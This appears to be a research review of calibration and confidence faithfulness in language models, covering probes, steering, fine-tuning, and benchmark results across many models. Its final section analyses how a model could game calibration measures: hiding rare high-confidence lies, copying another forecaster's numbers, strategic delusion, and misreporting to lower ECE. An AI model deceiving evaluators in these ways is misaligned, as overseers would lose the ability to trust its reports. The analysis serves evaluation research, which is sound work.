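In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

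This suggests that the model's stated confidence depends little on the information that predicts its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the two conflict. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so unrelated directions would also give a value near 0. Perpendicular directions can still carry related information if activity along both tends to rise together. Miao and Ungar checked for this by using ten directions for each quantity instead of one. After they removed all ten for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explained variance, so most of the accuracy information lay outside those ten directions.

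In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), Ji, Yu and colleagues found a single direction in a model's internal states that governs how uncertain its wording is. This direction correlated moderately with how much the meaning of sampled answers varied, so how closely stated uncertainty matches internal uncertainty depends on which internal estimate researchers choose.

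The similarity between the directions also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions by subtracting averages, the cosine similarity was as high as 0.26 with a prompt that asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 with one that asked for a confidence and then a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Podolak and Verma, in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that making DeepSeek R1-32B reason at length before its final answer greatly improved its stated confidence. The two results may differ because Podolak and Verma's model reasoned first and could use that reasoning when it stated its confidence.

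### Steering the number toward the probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar used steering to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. They collected activations under 11 prompts that encouraged responses ranging from extreme caution to near-certainty, then computed the steering vector v from the difference between activations with high and low stated confidence on the same question. With Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, changing the steering strength α from −0.75 to 0.75 raised the average stated confidence from 18% to 86%.

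Their method then has two stages:

1. A probe reads the activations at the end of the question and estimates the chance of a correct answer. Isotonic regression corrects this estimate, which becomes the target.
2. A curve fitted on other questions shows how much steering usually produces each stated confidence. The method looks up the α for the target and applies it while the model states its confidence in a separate run.

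On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the model's success rate on each question, so they don't show whether the method can separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The comparison also leaves out the probe's own estimate, which a program could display without the 50 extra samples.

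### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may track a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, without telling them what would come next. The models then decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted this decision and how well it predicted correctness.

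Models stated their confidence on a ten-level scale. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the AUROC of stated confidence was higher for the decision than for correctness, by a median of 0.13. For token probability, the median difference was 0.018. The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in four reasoning models.

There is good evidence that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer as well as its chance of being right. Predicting abstention is not enough to show this, because if a model abstains whenever its stated confidence falls below some threshold, that confidence will predict abstention very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained but was close to chance at predicting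 correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

### Training the model to state a probe's estimate

A developer with access to a model's activations can use a probe to set training targets for stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations just before its answer. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first European City of Culture in the UK with 85% confidence, and they changed the 85% to 66% in both the reasoning and the final answer. They used another model to remove examples whose wording no longer fit the number, then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

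The table compares this with other targets. The last two columns are averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Training target | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of sampled answers that are correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of sampled answers that agree | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Right or wrong, with ConfTuner's loss | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
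| Probe's estimate for this answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average estimate for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The share of correct answers was a more accurate estimate of the model's success rate than the probe's estimate, but a worse training target. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's estimate because its activations contain the information needed. The share of correct answers also varies for reasons that the activations don't reflect, so the model can only memorise those differences for each training question.

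ConfTuner ranked answers better on the other sets but was less consistent. When a reply also mentioned a confidence in its reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points in 28% of cases with ConfTuner, compared with 0.1% after training toward the probe.

Cacioli's *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) applied a similar method with LoRA to eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion parameters, even a two-stage version closed only 66% of the gap, and this improvement appeared in the probabilities of the confidence tokens.

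Neither method can add information that the probe lacks. Xi and colleagues' probe mainly identified questions that the model could answer. Among several answers to the same question, it separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.650. When the model chose the same wrong option in every ordering of a multiple-choice question, the probe still gave an average confidence of 0.67.

### What a successful probe can show

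A successful probe shows that a classifier trained on graded answers can extract the information a model would need to state its confidence well. It doesn't show that the model uses or believes that information, so it doesn't establish Miao and Ungar's conclusion that the model has this knowledge but fails to read it out. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for attributing a belief to a model. Roughly, an internal representation should usually be right (accuracy), fit with related representations (coherence), work across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use).

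Probes often meet the first condition, but partly by recognising easy questions. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicted success from activations recorded before the model began its answer. An observer without access to the activations can also do much of this. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), classifiers that read only text predicted correctness about as well as, or better than, the model's own sampled confidence on three of six benchmarks.

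Probes may not work equally well across subjects. When Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to mathematics, it still ranked the answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

The hardest condition to establish is that the model uses its internal information when it states its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both correctness and confidence at positions where steering had no effect, so the information was present there without influencing the stated number. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.964 on a verification task where the model scored 50%. Miao and Ungar's steering doesn't establish use either, because they steered along the direction for stated confidence, and their own program, not the model, passed on the accuracy estimate.

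In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to use a probe to correct a model's mistakes. The probe detected wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B with an AUROC of 0.953. But steering away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and picking the solution with the best probe score worked less well than a majority vote. Asking the model to revise didn't help, and copying in activations from correct solutions often made its output incoherent. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". That is too strong as a general conclusion, because a model might use such a signal to lower its stated confidence even if it couldn't use it to repair its reasoning.

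### Internal estimates that disagree

Computing a faithfulness score requires an estimate of the model's internal confidence, and different estimates give different results. The table shows AUROCs for predicting correctness, taken from Yuan and colleagues' test on mathematics and from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, which used trivia.

| Source of confidence | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Gemma 3 4B, trivia |
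|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 | 0.805 |
| Repeated answers | 0.823 | 0.999 |
| P(True) | 0.721 | Not tested |
| Token-based measure | 0.676 | 0.701 |
| Stated confidence | 0.674 | 0.554 |

The 0.999 is inflated because that method used the answer key. Even without this figure, the conclusion depends on which estimate is compared with stated confidence. For Qwen, stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers about as well as token probability does, but far less well than the probe. Only the comparison with the probe therefore suggests that stated confidence omits much of the model's information.

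Whether a single reply counts as faithful can depend on whether internal confidence is measured by sampling or with a probe. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in a wrong answer that it repeats in all 20 samples, while a probe estimates a 40% chance that the answer is right. Under Yona and colleagues' formula, with the stated number as the decisiveness, faithfulness is 0.95 if internal confidence comes from sampling and 0.45 if it comes from the probe. Similarly, training a model to match a probe makes its stated confidence more faithful to that probe, but a measure based on sampling could still show a large gap.

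## How well calibrated released models are

People who test a commercial model from outside usually can't read its activations and often can't get its token probabilities. They have only the text it produces, so most of these tests use verbalised confidence or count how often the model declines to answer.

### Eleven models on six question sets

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five are marketed as reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The other six are chat models: Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

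On most questions, the models reasoned briefly, then gave an answer and a probability. For multiple-choice questions, they gave a probability for every option. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

The table breaks this down by question set and weights each model equally. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer from the dataset instead of answering the question itself, and about half of these answers are false.

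| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.5% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance test) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

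The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If each set counted equally, average confidence would be about 80% and average accuracy about 73%.

The logic puzzles show that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average confidence of 81% and got 42% of the puzzles right, while o3 had an average confidence of 82% and got 97% right. Only 86 puzzles remained after Michael and colleagues removed every question that any model failed to answer in a usable form.

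On HaluEval, average confidence ranged from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt presented the supplied answer as the model's own earlier answer. This may explain some of the overconfidence, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears in their own turn.

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

Ordinary questions make it hard to isolate the effect of difficulty, because hard and easy ones also differ in subject and style. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

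US government life tables supply the right probability. Suppose the person has reached age a, and the model guesses age k with a margin of r years. The chance that the guess is close enough is

p = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r.

Here q(i) is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and S(i) is the chance that a person aged a lives to age i. To use invented figures, if 60% of people aged a live to 78 and 5% of those die at that age, age 78 adds 0.03 to the sum. The method compares stated confidence with this exact probability, so luck in individual answers doesn't affect the result.

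The models' stated confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did. With a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
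| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Michael and colleagues measure difficulty as the probability that the best possible guess is wrong. If a model always made the best possible guess but ignored difficulty when stating its confidence, its overconfidence would rise by one point per point of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points for each point of difficulty.

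The finer-grained estimates came mainly from some of the reasoning models. Only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidences were multiples of five, compared with 99% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Yet Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.063, lower than any chat model's, so rounding explains little of the difference in ECE between reasoning and chat models.

Remembering the life tables may explain more. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the LifeEval responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence that reasoning models can be well calibrated without recalling the tables. On the 692 questions where its response showed no sign of them, its ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o on a similar set. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ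 in age, size and other training.

### How hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it needs no special explanation, such as a wish to look competent.

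A benchmark can give a misleading picture of a model's calibration if its questions are mostly hard or mostly easy for the model. Suppose a model's confidence equals its accuracy at 80%, but changes by only half a percentage point for each point of accuracy. On questions where its accuracy is 40%, its confidence is 60% and it looks badly overconfident. On questions where its accuracy is 96%, its confidence is 88% and it looks underconfident.

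Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short chart-reading quiz and a harder task that required combining facts from financial documents. The table compares two newer models' average confidence and accuracy when the document folder contained only relevant files.

| Model | Chart quiz: confidence | Accuracy | Document task: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
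| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | 91.8% | 89.4% |

On the document task, Fable 5 looks well calibrated and GPT-5.6 Sol looks overconfident. On the chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol looks well calibrated and Fable 5 looks underconfident. The document task was harder, but neither model's average confidence was lower on it.

Fable 5's individual confidences were nevertheless more useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the document task, Fable 5 was right 95% of the time when it stated at least 90% confidence, and 65% of the time when it stated between 80% and 89%. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. The answers came from only 41 questions, which each model answered three times. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the real overconfidence is probably somewhat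 smaller.

A benchmark built from questions that models fail can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right. If the benchmark's designers keep only the 20 questions it got wrong, its confidence on the benchmark is 80% and its accuracy is 0%. A similar model would probably fail many of the same questions, so it would look overconfident too.

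Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its organisers screened out questions that leading models could already answer, which is a problem for calibration results on the exam. Scale AI, one of the organisers, uses the models' stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error (the square root of an ECE with squared gaps). When the exam was new, most models had an error above 70%.

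These figures are out of date. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 on the exam. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 44.5%.

### ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions involve picturing a physical scene, a quarter need precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

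The main measure is the Brier score, and the researchers compare it with the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% every time. This person is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875.

Random guessing can get this score because the guesser states only chance-level confidence. The table shows twelve of the sixteen results, including a human volunteer's. The last column gives the Brier score each participant would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

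| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score from stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
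| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875, but someone who is wrong 75% of the time can get a low Brier score more easily than a model that is right about 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the five, yet they scored better than they would have by always stating their own accuracy, so their confidences carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which usually stated either about 25% or at least 80%, did far worse by either standard.

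According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores give little support for this, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 are tied to three decimal places. The two differ more on a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidences instead of using bins, with 0.115 for Gemini and 0.059 for Opus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show more clearly that calibration can differ from accuracy, since both got about 69% right but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was twice as high.

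GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but didn't improve further at high effort. The score there was 0.121, and the difference of 0.004 is well within the variation between runs.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 28% of these right. The volunteer also had a lower ECE than any model, though one person isn't a representative sample.

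### Predicting success on unsolved problems

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts, as with P(IK). In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that had already been solved or had faulty statements, and the model then tried to settle the other 87.

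The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of settling each of the 87 open conjectures, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its forecasts had an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

The forecasts did help rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used related proofs.

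Letting the model choose these problems doesn't explain its overconfidence. Selecting problems that a model fails can make a calibrated model look overconfident, but selecting them by the model's own confidence can't. When a calibrated model states 60%, it succeeds 60% of the time, whichever other forecasts the researchers discard. The experiment didn't measure how accurate the model's forecasts below 50% would have been.

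### Willingness to decline

For the newest models, Artificial Analysis publishes a different kind of figure. Its AA-Omniscience test, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

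The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. The Gemini 4, Claude and GPT-6 Astra figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | 59% |
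| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A hallucination rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not to 59% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79% at max effort. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is high because that 12% is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and fewer than 5% wrong, and mostly declined to answer the rest.

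The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains, not how well calibrated its numerical confidence is. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same perfectly calibrated confidence: 90% on 50 questions and 20% on another 50. One answers everything, gets 55 right and 45 wrong, and has a hallucination rate of 100%. The other answers only when its confidence is above 50%, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and has a rate of 9%. Meyer and colleagues point out that good calibration doesn't prevent avoidable errors if confidence never affects what the model does.

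A low rate isn't necessarily better, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The net score partly corrects for this by rewarding answers whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, although a doctor and a quiz player would want very different thresholds.

The effort setting can change the rate a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. High is also the top setting for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The table therefore compares several companies' highest settings, which may involve different amounts of reasoning.

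Rates have fallen substantially since the test began, though not steadily. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) reported 81% for GPT-5 at high effort and 64% for Grok 4. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort. The rate then rose with GPT-6.2 Astra. Version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so small differences from earlier results may reflect the new question set.

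### Why results differ between tests

A released model's calibration can vary widely between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was 0.01 on the logic puzzles, 0.03 on SciQ, 0.15 on BoolQ and 0.20 on ConfidenceBench. The tests differed in both their questions and their prompts. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option on multiple-choice questions, whereas ConfidenceBench asks only for the probability of the chosen answer.

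Studies also differ in how they treat missing answers. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Many of the refusals it recorded came from models that wouldn't quote copyrighted books, so a company's copyright policy can affect its model's calibration score.

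Developers' own figures can be just as hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed the same day. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% the same month. OpenAI said most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation is far too small to explain the gap, so the two rates must measure different things.

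Outside tests also can't show why one model is better calibrated than another. A low hallucination rate could come from a reward for declining to answer, from fine-tuning on uncertain answers, or from an instruction that the developer adds to every prompt. Outsiders can't separate these causes in a closed model, because that would require training versions of it that differ in only one of them.

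## Why a calibrated model need not be honest

A model can be calibrated without being honest, or the reverse, because a calibration test needs only an answer key, while honesty depends on what the model itself takes to be true or likely.

### Honesty, truthfulness, accuracy and calibration

Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent any of its internal states. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, use a narrower definition that lets a system keep things to itself. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

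- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and its beliefs are true. A system that is only honest can still state falsehoods that it believes. A system that never states anything is trivially honest, so Evans and colleagues also want systems to state the truth when asked.

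The same definition works for confidence. Let b be the probability the model internally assigns to its answer being right, and c the confidence it states. The model is honest about its confidence if c = b for every answer, whether or not the answers are right. Calibration compares c with how often the answers are right, and doesn't involve b.

| Property | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The model's statements with the facts |
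| Accuracy | The model's answers with the answer key |
| Calibration | Stated confidence with the success rate over many answers |
| Honesty | The model's statements with its beliefs |

It is unclear what counts as a belief in a language model, and different estimates of internal confidence often disagree. Evans and colleagues suggest attributing beliefs to a system when they predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. The examples below assume that the model's beliefs are known.

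### Calibrated but dishonest, honest but miscalibrated

Suppose a model believes that half of its answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half a 25% chance, and that these beliefs are calibrated. Overall, 60% of its answers are right. If it states 60% every time, its ECE is 0, yet every report differs from its belief by 35 percentage points. Honest reports would also have an ECE of 0, but their AUROC would be 0.86 instead of 0.5. The low AUROC shows that the constant 60% is uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model is dishonest, because a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would get the same scores.

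Lin and colleagues point out that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it doesn't share. Suppose an outside forecaster assigns 80% confidence to 50 of a model's answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% confidence to another 50, of which 20 are right. The model believes every answer has a 70% chance of being right but reports the forecaster's numbers. The copied numbers have an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.71. Honest reports of 70% would have an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.5, so the dishonest reports do better on both measures. Such a forecaster could be another language model, since Kapoor and colleagues found that one model can judge another's answers well.

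A sensible person who trusted the forecaster would come to believe its numbers and could then repeat them honestly. A model that copies those numbers is dishonest only if its own estimate stays at 70%.

Rare lies also have little effect on ECE and AUROC, because both are averages. Suppose a model's confidence is calibrated on 9,990 questions, but on ten others it gives answers it knows are false and states 99% confidence. The lies raise ECE by at most 10 × 0.99 / 10,000, or about 0.001. In a test of this size, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.01 if its answers are spread evenly over ten bins. If the other answers include 1,990 errors and have an AUROC of 0.80, the lies can't lower AUROC below 0.796.

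The model could hide ten lies completely by stating 99% confidence both in them and in 990 answers that it is certain are right. Exactly 99% of the 1,000 answers would then be correct, matching its stated confidence. Evans and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a system assigns 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. This misleads listeners slightly about the true statements and badly about the false one. They compare the system to a person who is careful to be truthful in order to win trust, except for one high-stakes lie.

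Evans and colleagues consider certifying AI systems by searching for their worst falsehoods as well as measuring how often they state falsehoods on average. A small random test is likely to miss rare lies. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a test of 200 questions has an 82% chance of containing none.

An honest model can also be poorly calibrated. If a model believes that each of its answers has a 90% chance of being right, states 90%, and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.30. Training it to state 60% would reduce the ECE to 0. But if the training changed the stated number and not the belief, it would make the model less honest.

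| Model | ECE | AUROC | Honest about its confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 95% or 25%, always states 60% | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Believes 70%, copies a forecaster | 0 | 0.71 | No |
| Tells ten lies in 10,000 answers | Rises by at most 0.001 | Falls by at most 0.004 | Not on those ten |
| Believes and states 90%, is right 60% of the time | 0.30 | 0.5 | Yes |

AUROC would flag the model that always states 60%, but also the sincere model that always states 90%. It would miss the copied forecasts and almost certainly the ten lies.

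If tests check only for honesty, a system that benefits from stating a falsehood could pass them by coming to believe it. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and a developer could cause it on purpose. A calibration test would catch such false beliefs if they affected enough answers.

### How misreporting can lower ECE

ECE can also favour misreporting directly. Suppose a forecaster knows that one answer has a 0.4 chance of being right and another has a 0.6 chance. If it reports these numbers, each answer falls into its own bin. The gap for the first answer is 0.6 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so the expected gap is

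0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

The second answer also has an expected gap of 0.48, so the expected ECE is 0.48.

If the forecaster reports 0.5 for both answers, they share a bin. With probability 0.52, exactly one answer is right and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0. Otherwise both are right or both are wrong, and the gap is 0.5. The expected ECE is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, half that of the truthful reports.

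More data shrinks this advantage but doesn't remove it. With 100 answers of each kind, the truthful reports have an expected ECE of about 0.039, compared with about 0.028 for a constant report of 0.5. Choosing between prompts or models by ECE therefore slightly favours those that obscure real differences in confidence.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example where the advantage doesn't shrink as the number of answers grows. The true chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and each distinct report forms its own group. Truthful reports are almost certainly all different, so every group contains one answer and has a gap of at least 1/3. If every report is 0.5 instead, the error approaches 0 as more answers are added.

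They also prove that replacing all the reports with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes. Every answer then falls into the same bin, where overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. The same result holds for several other calibration measures.

Forecasters who see results as they go have another reason to misreport. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, mention a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain while knowing that it will rain. This can lower the forecaster's ECE. Suppose it has rained on only four of the ten days for which the forecaster gave 50%. A truthful forecast of 100% for the next day would give an ECE of 0.091 over all 11 days. With a forecast of 50%, it would have rained on five of the 11 days given 50%, and the ECE would be 0.045.

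### A truthful measure of calibration

A measure is truthful if forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is truthful, like any proper scoring rule. A calibration measure should also approach 0 for every calibrated forecaster, which the Brier score doesn't do.

Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure with both properties, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It divides the answers at a threshold q, with confidences below q in one bin and the rest in the other. In each bin, it adds up the differences c − y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and squares the total. For N answers, the error is

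(1/N²) × [(Σ (c − y) over answers with c < q)² + (Σ (c − y) over answers with c ≥ q)²],

averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. If a forecaster reports the true chances p, the expected squared total in a bin is the variance of its number of correct answers, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over the bin. The sum over both bins is the same wherever the threshold falls, so moving answers between bins doesn't change the expected error. For any other reports, the expected error is this sum divided by N², plus a nonnegative penalty. A binned ECE with squared gaps lacks this property because it divides each squared total by the size of the bin, so a forecaster can lower the expected score by putting many answers into one bin.

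For the answers with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, truthful reports have an expected error of (0.24 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.12. Reporting 0.5 for both also gives 0.12, because the two misstatements cancel, so misreporting no longer helps. It increases the expected error if the questions are drawn at random, so that each answer is equally likely to have a chance of 0.4 or 0.6. Half the time both answers have the same chance, and a report of 0.5 is then wrong in the same direction for both. Averaged over all draws, reporting 0.5 has an expected error of 0.125, while truthful reports stay at 0.12. Hartline and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is the only best strategy when questions are drawn at random in this way.

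The result assumes that the forecaster makes all its predictions before seeing any results and that outcomes are independent, which fails if several questions depend on the same fact. It is still unknown whether a perfectly truthful measure exists for forecasts made one after another. Qiao and Zhao prove that in that setting no calibration measure can simultaneously be truthful, give a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coin flips, and guarantee that people who act on low-error forecasts won't have much to regret. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise affects the probability of each event.

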